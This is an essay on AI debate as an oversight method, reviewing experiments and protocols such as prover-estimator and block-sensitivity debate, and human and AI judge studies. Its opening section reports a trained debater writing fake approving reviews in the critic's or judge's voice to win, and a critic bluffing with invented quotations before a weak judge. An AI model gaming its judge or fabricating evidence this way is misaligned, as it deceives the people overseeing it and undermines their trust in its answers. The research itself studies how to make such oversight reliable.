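The third study, the Google DeepMind experiment published in August, did train the debaters. When Bob was absent, Alice wrote imaginary reviews into her own solutions. In the problem about the secretary's letters, she included one in which Bob "can't find flaws" and another in which a judge called the answer clean and correct. She was impersonating Bob or the judge in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

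Kenton and colleagues didn't see this behaviour in the debates with a real Bob. With him, Alice closed about 45% of the gap between her best accuracy without a critic and the 77.3% the model reached when trained with an answer key. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without Bob it peaked and then fell. This is probably the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Debate was slower, though, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

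Some of Bob's objections caught real errors, as a designer would hope. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. She used a condition on a cubic equation to derive a minimum for one sum, and she based her answer on it. Bob correctly replied, within a 100-word limit, that the equation has only one real solution at that value, while the problem needs three positive ones, and Alice lost.

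Bob also learned to quibble, for instance about whether the numbers in a problem were meant to be real or complex. This won him some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did.

Bob's instructions about his duties hardly mattered. One version of his prompt made him an "Honest Broker", who had to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. Another told him to attack, and if he could find no error, to point the judge to the part of the solution most in need of checking. Both versions of Bob developed the same habits, because the reward in each case was the share of the votes Alice lost. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she likewise learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since that was an easier way to win. A burden assigned in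 a debater's prompt will probably not survive training unless the judge enforces it or the reward reflects it.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted his claims. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and nearly restored her accuracy to its level with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference. Alice answered in capital letters and accused Bob in turn, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

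The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a well-prompted critic was enough. In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, critics that did not learn alongside Alice, the proposer, were no better for her than having no critic, or were worse. The difference may come from how strongly each study optimized the proposer. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions can't teach a model anything new, whereas Alice had a whole training run to learn what a fixed critic misses.

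Kenton and colleagues also kept Alice's model fixed and used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether by attacking Alice or supporting her. He improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for simply stating whether her answer was right, he learned to do it well. This suggests that Bob could often tell a good solution from a bad one but had more trouble getting the judge to agree. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too erratic to learn from. Developers couldn't train a critic this way on the questions debate is meant for, because those have no answer key.

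## When failure to find a flaw shows that there is none

The weight a judge should give an unrefuted argument depends on how likely it was to have a flaw in the first place and how often the critic finds flaws.

### How much silence proves

Suppose that an argument has a flaw with probability *p*, and that the critic would expose a flaw with probability *d*. The critic stays silent if the argument is sound, which has probability 1 − *p*, or if it has a flaw that the critic misses, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). After a silence, the probability that the argument is sound is therefore

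(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *d*)).

If *p* is 0.5, silence from a critic with a *d* of 0.9 raises the probability that the argument is sound to 0.91. If *d* is 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.53. Accepting every unrefuted claim amounts to assuming that *d* is 1, while giving silence no weight amounts to assuming that it is 0. In the bridge debate, suppose one deck in ten is too weak and Ben would point out a weak deck half the time. His silence should raise the judge's confidence in the deck from 90% to 95%.

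A judge could make up for a poor critic by using many. If 22 critics each had a *d* of 0.1 and missed flaws independently, all of them finding no flaw would be about as much evidence as one critic with a *d* of 0.9 finding none. But copies of the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, and when they do, the extra copies add little.

The formula also assumes that critics never object to a sound argument. Let *f* be the chance that they do. The probability that an argument is sound after a silence becomes

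(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)).

If an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and a critic objects to 90% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones, the argument is 83% likely to be sound when the critic stays silent and 36% likely when the critic objects. If the critic objected to flawed and sound arguments equally often, silence would not change the probability that the argument is sound. Kenton and colleagues wrote instructions for a dishonest critic, Bob, telling him to defend Alice's answer if it was wrong and to invent a plausible error if it was right. If Bob followed these perfectly, his failure to object would prove that Alice was wrong.

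Philosophers call an inference from missing evidence an argument from ignorance, and textbooks list it as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second sounds much better, although both rely on missing evidence. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. On this account, the strength of the drug argument depends on how often tests detect a harmful drug (*d*) and how often they clear a safe one (1 − *f*). *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) treats other supposed fallacies, including begging the question, in the same way.

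Some theorists instead explain fallacies as violations of discussion rules, such as the rule that people must defend a position when challenged. Hahn and colleagues object that this cannot explain why some arguments from ignorance are stronger than others in the same kind of discussion. A fixed default in a debate has the same weakness, because it treats all failures to show a flaw alike.

A judge who accepts a claim because nobody has refuted it reasons as in the ghost example. Hahn and colleagues argue that this reasoning can be good if the record is complete enough. Suppose you ask whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You learn nothing from this if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has, you know he is coming. If Smith was equally likely beforehand to come or stay away, and half the staff have replied, the formula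 gives a two-thirds probability that he is coming.

Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate arguments of this form from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.4, but the argument that a book must be on the library shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing averaged 6.2. So people seem to give such arguments more credit when they trust that the alternative would have been recorded.

Failure to find a flaw is also evidence only if someone looked for one. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Finding none is evidence that no bear has visited, but only if someone searched and no friend at the cabin likes to cover up tracks. A debate judge can't easily tell whether the critic searched. Ben may have said nothing about the deck because he had checked its rating, or because he spent all his time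 on the girders. Two debaters who had learned to cooperate against the judge could hide flaws, as the friend hides tracks.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A critic's failure to point out a flaw is most troubling when the critic knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. An obfuscated argument has a few false steps, but there are too many steps to check, and neither debater knows which ones are false.

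One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody is known to have found. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and gives a two-step proof that the test can be trusted. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

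The example does not work as stated. One prime factor of RSA-2048 must be below its square root and the other above it, so the honest debater can always identify the false claim by comparing X with the square root. The dishonest debater can avoid this by dividing only the numbers up to the square root, which include exactly one of the factors. An honest debater who could always tell which part contained that factor could find it in about 1,024 rounds by repeatedly halving the range. Finding the flaw is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

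The honest debater can only say that one of the two steps must be wrong, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. If the judge accepts this as a refutation, either debater can defeat any long argument, true or false, but if the judge requires the critic to name the faulty step, the dishonest argument stands.

Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one. A judge with time to check enough steps to tell the two arguments apart could have both debaters write out their whole arguments, as the demand for positive proof requires.

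The two arguments differ in *d*. Mathematicians would probably find a mistake in a short proof that a primality test works, whereas nobody expects them to find a factor of RSA-2048. The honest debater can tell the judge this, and Barnes and Christiano think it might work, so they don't regard this example as a real problem for debate. But the honest debater must then not only defend the proof but also convince the judge that their opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

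Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why this may be impossible in other cases. It may not be true, the honest debater may not know whether it is, or they may know it for reasons they can't explain to the judge. When a commenter suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated, Barnes replied that an expert may distrust an argument only because another approach to the problem feels cleaner. Experts can also be wrong about how easy a mistake is to find, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

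Their formal-logic example shows how to build an obfuscated argument for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. The debater then supports each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C. In the table, an arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false.

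| Step | What it helps to support | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A ⇒ F | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A ⇒ F | A is true and C is false |

The four conditions cover every possibility without overlapping, so exactly one step is false. If A, B and C are independent, each step has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. A critic who picks a step at random has a *d* of 0.25, and failing to find the flaw raises a 50% prior only to 57%. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps, so the critic's chance falls to about 0.1% and failure leaves the prior almost unchanged.

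In a debate about physics, a judge would be suspicious of an arbitrary statement, so the debater needs one that sounds relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer. They found that they could probably do this for every physics question they had been studying.

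Barnes and Christiano had also introduced rules that let debaters express this kind of doubt. An honest debater can say that A is 50% likely, and that if A is true, the next step has no chance of being true. Such statements describe the situation accurately, but the judge still has to choose between one debater who is sure of a bottom-level claim and another who is slightly less sure. In one partly expanded honest argument, the largest disagreement over any such claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

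### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way to let the critic's doubt count. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them without having to say which one is wrong, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are off.

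1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He can say, for example, that exactly one of two is false and that either is equally likely.
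4. The protocol compares these with his probability for the current claim. If they don't match, and Alice named the right direction, Bob pays her in proportion to the gap. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to be the next current claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes. At the last level the judge decides the claim directly, and the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities in the comparison.

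Suppose Alice uses the formal-logic construction to argue for F, which both debaters know is false. Bob gives F no chance of being true. Alice claims A, and that A implies F. Bob says that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This matches his estimate for F, so neither debater is penalized. Alice picks A and must bet on whether 50% is too high or too low, but she doesn't know which. She splits A into two further steps, and Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true, which matches his estimate for A. The judge checks one step and finds it true three times out of four. Alice breaks even on average whichever way she bets, and she got no opening reward because Bob gave F no chance.

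Bob has kept Alice from earning anything, even though he hasn't found the flaw. In effect, the burden of refutation (not the paper's term) has shifted from Bob, who had to justify his doubts about her argument, to Alice, who now has to justify her objections to his odds. If neither debater can find a flaw, Alice can't profit from that.

An honest Alice needs a way to win against a Bob who doubts everything. Suppose her claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are true, and all three are. With one level of splitting, the paper's formula gives stakes of 4/9 for the opening, 2/3 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's round. The table shows Alice's average reward against three possible strategies for Bob. Alice always says Bob's probability is too low, unless he is already certain she is right.

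| Bob's strategy | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's round | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then accepts all three subclaims | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then doubts the subclaims enough to match | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In the last row, Bob has to assign an 80% probability to two of the three subclaims being false, so he gives each one a 53% chance of being false. Alice can then pick any subclaim, and the judge will confirm that it is true. Bob does best by accepting the claim from the start.

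### Why the argument has to be stable

The honest Alice in that example relies on a claim that can survive one bad subclaim. If all her subclaims had to be true, Bob could spread his doubt more thinly. Suppose her true argument has ten levels, each step depends on two others, and every step has to hold. Bob can deny the main claim outright while expressing only 0.1% doubt about each of the 1,024 claims at the bottom. With the stakes growing by a factor of 1.5 per level, as in the table, he loses about 0.001 on average. He would lose 0.012 by accepting the claim, so he gains by lying.

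The protocol therefore requires stability, which limits how much small errors can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The two-out-of-three argument has a ρ of 1.5, and an argument that needs both of two steps has a ρ of 2. The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead, and became co-authors.

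Designers could set the stakes for a ρ of 2, which would make honesty the better strategy in the ten-level example. An honest Alice would then receive at least 1/2^11, or about 0.0005, and training could need thousands of debates to get a useful signal. Her guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level.

Prover-estimator debate changes what each side has to show. Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims and find an argument that doesn't collapse when a few of them are in doubt. Bob must give odds that she can't beat. If Alice knows a true answer but can defend it only with an unstable argument, she loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one. A user shouldn't read such a loss as evidence that the answer is false.

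Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence for the truth, because most of them will still be right if a few are wrong. But a judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, since three reports that copied the same faulty measurement would look like a stable argument. In software, stability would require Alice to write enough tests to show that her code works even if Bob distrusts any one of them.

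The proof that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to almost no profit has practical limits. It starts with Bob giving all possibilities equal odds. Whenever Alice has a way of betting that would make money on average, the proof adjusts the odds to remove it, and it shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists and doesn't need much more computation than Alice, but he would still have to be found through training. The bound on his computation also grows as *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split. That is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice may still profit from lying on some of them.

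Commenters on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised two further problems. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the debaters are supposed to have the same abilities, for instance by being the same model, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Another commenter pointed out that Alice could choose subclaims that people systematically misjudge. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and Alice could exploit either. Irving called this a big issue. Later protocols might resist some kinds of systematic error, but this one has no general defence against it.

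Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She sees two main hopes: that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, or that researchers find a protocol that recognises when the debaters would have known which part of an argument contained a flaw. Irving agreed with her.

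### Choosing which step to check at random

Li and colleagues designed a protocol that guarantees a minimum value of *d*, so the judge doesn't have to guess how good the critic is. Bob still picks one of Alice's subclaims for the next round, but he doesn't have to know which one is false. He picks at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

Bob looks for groups of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. He then weights the subclaims so that each group's weights add up to at least 1 and the total over all subclaims is as small as possible. This smallest total, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ in the stability condition. Bob picks one subclaim, choosing each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she misreported must form one of these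 groups, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

Suppose the lorry can cross the bridge safely if the deck is strong enough and at least two of three independent surveys pass the girders. Ada says that all four subclaims are true. An error about the deck alone would reverse the conclusion, so the deck has a weight of 1. Reversing it through the surveys would take two errors, so each survey has a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so Ben picks the deck 40% of the time and each survey 20%. If the deck is too weak, he catches the mistake in 40% of debates without having suspected the deck. If two of the surveys failed the girders, he also catches it 40% of the time. After ten debates, the chance that he has caught a false conclusion at least once is 99.4%.

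In a debate with several levels, the chance of following a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level, and these chances multiply. In the earlier example of the published papers, ρ is 4, so the chance of following a lie through five levels to the bottom is at least 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates in which Alice never loses would give a *d* of 0.95 and raise a prior of 50% to 95%. The number of debates needed grows by a factor of roughly ρ with each added level.

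An honest Alice wins every debate if she can answer her subclaims and keep the sensitivity of each split below an agreed limit. If she exceeds the limit, she loses even if she is right. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the claim, so ρ is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50.

This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. It works for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the older prover-estimator protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training needs several updates to Bob for every update to Alice to keep him up with her.

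The table compares what happens in three recursive protocols when Alice's argument is false.

| Protocol | What Bob has to do | Result if neither debater can find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate (Irving and colleagues) | Pick a false subclaim | Alice usually wins |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give odds that Alice can't beat | Alice earns almost nothing on average |
| Block-sensitivity debate (Li and colleagues) | Show that the split is too sensitive, or pick a subclaim with the calculated probabilities | Alice loses at a known minimum rate |

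The new protocol treats the human judge's answers at the bottom of each debate as true by definition, which is a weakness. If judges got 1% of these answers wrong, an honest Alice would lose about 30 of 3,000 debates, and a liar whom Bob catches once in 1,024 debates would lose about 33. A single loss would no longer prove a lie, and the judge would need many more debates to tell an honest Alice from a liar.

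Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. To be right at least 90% of the time, any method needs at least 0.8ρ^d questions, where d is the number of levels. For a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 820 questions, including both Bob's and the judge's. This is because, for any plan with fewer questions, there is some set of bottom-level answers that would reverse the conclusion, and the plan is unlikely to ask about any of them. The bound applies to arguments whose bottom-level questions are all different and whose splits all have a sensitivity of at least ρ.

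A protocol might get round this limit by exploiting how judgements are made, as interactive proofs in mathematics exploit the internal structure of a calculation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since it would be like reading the code that a person's mind runs on. They leave open whether Bob could do better by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

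### Prover-estimator debate with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. Alice and Bob started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided each final claim by a majority of several checks.

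They ran up to 100 rounds of training, with three debates per question in each. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth, so that Bob could adapt to her as the theory requires. But they trained Bob to match the larger models' answers about the subclaims rather than to beat Alice. The loss was the squared difference between his probability and the answer.

Neither debater clearly learned anything. Early on, Bob's errors varied a little less than those of an untrained copy, but his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was usually negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou got similar results with models of about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training the largest one for 120 rounds took four days. In a debate they published from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant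 to support. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although he had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou fairly warn that training may not find the honest strategy even when the rules make it the best one, especially since the theory only shows that a good Bob exists. They also argue that the failures are structural and not a result of the small scale, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A prover who can't write a relevant subclaim is too weak to test the protocol, and Kenton and colleagues got debaters to learn with a much more capable model and simpler rules. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and a debate with an ordinary challenger, but report no results for either.

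They also didn't include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the study didn't test whether Bob's odds can defeat obfuscation. They propose that future researchers first make the judge reliable and train Bob on his own until his probabilities are accurate, and test hidden flaws only at the end. Irving wrote in 2025 that most experiments since the original debate paper had been underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wants future experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably instead of whether they beat a baseline.

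## What judges require of each side

A judge who engages deeply with a debate, as Barnes wants, will end up telling the debaters what they still have to show. Between rounds, Michael and colleagues let their judges ask questions, explain how they understood the argument and place burdens on either debater, and they recommend the same for future experiments. On this view, a designer doesn't have to decide in advance whether to accept or reject unsettled claims, because the judge can ask a debater to settle them.

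### Letting the judge assign the burdens

The main advantage of this approach is that the judge can fit the burden to the question. In the bridge debate, the two defaults produced opposite verdicts because nobody had quoted the deck's rating. A judge with a turn to speak could tell Ada that one quotation about the deck would be enough. If the deck's rating in the file is 45 tonnes, she quotes it and wins. If it is 25 tonnes, she has to quote it and lose, or dodge the request in front of the judge. Either way, the judge can decide without using a default, though the debate takes one more round.

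Debaters also need to know what the judge doubts. In pilot sessions, Michael and colleagues kept the judge silent and let the debaters continue until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point to the judge's satisfaction, and their opponents could bait them into going over it again. Many of these debates ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their argument was. In the final design, the judge could tell the debaters what was missing, as the judge of the human debate about "The Cool War" did.

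Michael and colleagues wanted to see what norms judges would develop on their own. Irving and colleagues had proposed that judges should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still developed a norm against lying, and usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. For future debates, the researchers suggest that judges and debaters could agree on norms openly. For example, a judge might announce that every claim needs a response, which would create a burden of refutation for that debate. Researchers could then compare the verdicts with those reached under other norms.

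A judge risks asking the wrong side for something impossible, because the judge knows less than anyone else in the debate about what each side could prove. The judge who wanted GPT-4 to disprove a business rivalry that the story never mentioned did this. A judge who explains what would be convincing also explains it to the dishonest debater. If Ben hears the judge ask about the deck, he learns that the judge is undecided about it and can spend his remaining speeches casting doubt on how the engineers rated it.

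There is little evidence on whether the judge's questions improve verdicts. At New York University, judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. Earlier experiments on the same kind of stories, with no questions and at most two turns, found that debate did not help. But judges in those experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds, which may have made them pay less attention to the debaters. In preliminary runs with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy. They left questions out of their main experiments, and they cite a similar 2024 result by Khan and colleagues.

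### The New York University verdicts

Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debate team, completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

| Format | Sessions | Judge chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

When people did the arguing, the difference between debate and consultancy was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the study, in June, so the two groups of sessions also differ in who took part. They detected no difference between the formats when GPT-4 did the arguing, but its debating is a poor guide to what current models can do.

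Michael and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts in human debates and consultancies by cause, and a verdict could have several causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies with wrong verdicts, which gives the counts below for the main causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 11 | 5 |
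| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side did not respond to the other side | 5 | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 | 1 |
| Judge stopped right after switching sides | 2 | 1 |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 13 |

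The last row accounts for 52% of the wrong consultancies, which happened because the judge had the whole burden of drawing out evidence. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot a dishonest consultant when it lied badly, but could keep doubting an honest one however long the session went on. In effect, these judges expected the consultant to prove its honesty, which it had no way to do.

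The table has no category for burdens that the judge placed on the wrong side. The first row may include such cases, because the researchers defined it as a failure to present important evidence "when needed", and the judge partly decides what is needed. There may also be no such cases. Even with the right category, 24 debates would be too few to measure well how often judges misplace burdens. If someone reread all 24 and found no misplaced burden, the true share among wrong verdicts could still be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level. The table also leaves out debates in which a judge made an unfair demand and the honest side won anyway.

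The feedback form might be a better source, because judges reported on it after each session whether they had communicated any specific questions or expectations to the debaters. Comparing their answers with the transcripts would show how often judges imposed a burden of proof, on which side, and whether that side could have met it.

Eight of the 24 debates that judges got wrong ended after one round or right after the judge switched sides. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round in both cases. Without that round, a judge can decide the debate on a requirement that neither debater knew about.

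### What to ask for

The feedback sessions also produced advice on how judges could get more out of a consultant, most of it about which demands to make.

A dishonest consultant can deny that the other answer has any support, so the participants recommended asking for evidence that disproves it. Replying "It's not in the story" is then not enough. This helps when the story contradicts the wrong answer, because an honest consultant can quote the contradiction. It backfires when the story never addresses the wrong answer, as in the GPT-4 session about the business rival.

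A consultant's failure to disprove a claim is weak evidence of dishonesty if honest consultants often fail too. If honest consultants succeed 60% of the time and dishonest ones appear to succeed 30% of the time, a failure should lower a judge's confidence that the consultant is honest from 50% to 36%. That is enough to justify more questions but not a verdict.

Other suggestions put the same burden on honest and dishonest consultants, since anyone with the text can comply. The judge can name a passage by its line numbers and ask to see more of it, or ask for a random stretch of the story that the consultant hasn't mentioned. Random requests rarely turn up anything useful. In a story of average length, a random 500-character block has about a 1.5% chance of containing a particular 100-character passage. Asking for the text around a quotation probably works better, since the part that counts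 against the consultant's answer is often nearby, as it was in "The Cool War".

Judges could also describe how they thought the other answer might be true and ask the consultant to respond. Consultants of both kinds then tried harder to find evidence against that account, which gave the judge more chances to catch a lie. One suggestion for judges questioning AI consultants was to write "only reply with quotes or I'll vote against you". This is the study's clearest example of a burden of production with its penalty stated in advance.

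### Which way AI judges lean

An AI judge can rule on the same thousand answers several times, so its tendencies are easier to measure than a person's. One tendency that Elasky and colleagues measured was how readily the judge accepted the proposer's answer. If a judge accepts more answers than are right, it is deciding doubtful cases in the proposer's favor, and the critic bears the burden of proof even though nobody assigned it. If the judge accepts fewer, the proposer bears the burden.

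This lean equals the share of all questions on which the judge accepted a wrong answer minus the share on which it rejected a right one. The table gives it in percentage points for the five pairs of models in the May 2026 paper. The first two pairs worked on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and the other three worked on programming problems.

| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Answer and proposer's defence (consultancy) | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
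|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +2.5 | +17.5 | +9.2 | +8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | −5.0 | +25.2 | +18.4 | +17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +12.3 | +12.5 | +4.5 | +5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +9.3 | +8.9 | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −2.5 | +3.0 | −0.3 | +7.4 |

On the puzzles, hearing the proposer defend its answer unopposed moved the Gemini judge 15 points towards acceptance and the Opus judge 30 points. Adding a critic's opening to the answer cut the Qwen3.5-35B judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 35 percentage points and hardly changed its acceptance of right ones. The Opus judge, when shown only an answer, rejected many right ones because it couldn't solve the puzzles itself. The critic's opening raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5,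 so a critic who is free to agree can strengthen the proposer's case.

A lean towards acceptance isn't always a mistake. The Qwen3.5-122B proposer was right on 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that couldn't check them would do best by accepting everything, for a lean of +26. The Opus judge leaned much further towards acceptance in full debate than when it saw only the answer, yet its error rate fell from 37% to 19%. The change in lean between formats is more informative than the lean itself, because it reflects how the added speeches affected the judge.

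Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure with this lean in mind. A judge who always gives the same verdict can have high accuracy if most answers deserve that verdict. For the Opus pair, a judge who accepted every answer would have been right about 61% of the time. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. Each F1 score combines how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it with the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The judge who accepted everything would get an F1 of 0 for rejecting wrong answers and a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

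*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post they rewrote in June, describes the same experiments as the May paper with a set of mathematics problems added, so it is not independent support for that paper. A commenter on the post who had worked on earlier debate studies objected that macro-F1 might itself favour debate, because it rewards a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random has 0.40.

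Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect is real but small. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the judge accepted 79.0% of programming answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.01, whereas the actual difference was 0.14. Elasky and colleagues also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which averages zero for any judge who guesses. Debate still beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and subject. Accuracy gains in those five ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 points.

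Some of that advantage arises because judges do worse when they hear an unopposed defence. On the mathematics problems, all three judges' macro-F1 scores were 0.07 to 0.11 lower after consultancy than when they saw the answer alone. Full debate improved on the answer alone for only one of the three. The commenter also pointed out that a critic who is allowed to agree isn't an adversary, and called the setup a scaffolded grader. Judges might lean differently when the critic has to attack.

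### What a rebuttal changes

A rebuttal lets the proposer meet the burden that the critic's objection creates, but Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. For the three pairs of models in which debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed on 94% to 99% of the questions in the May paper, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening.

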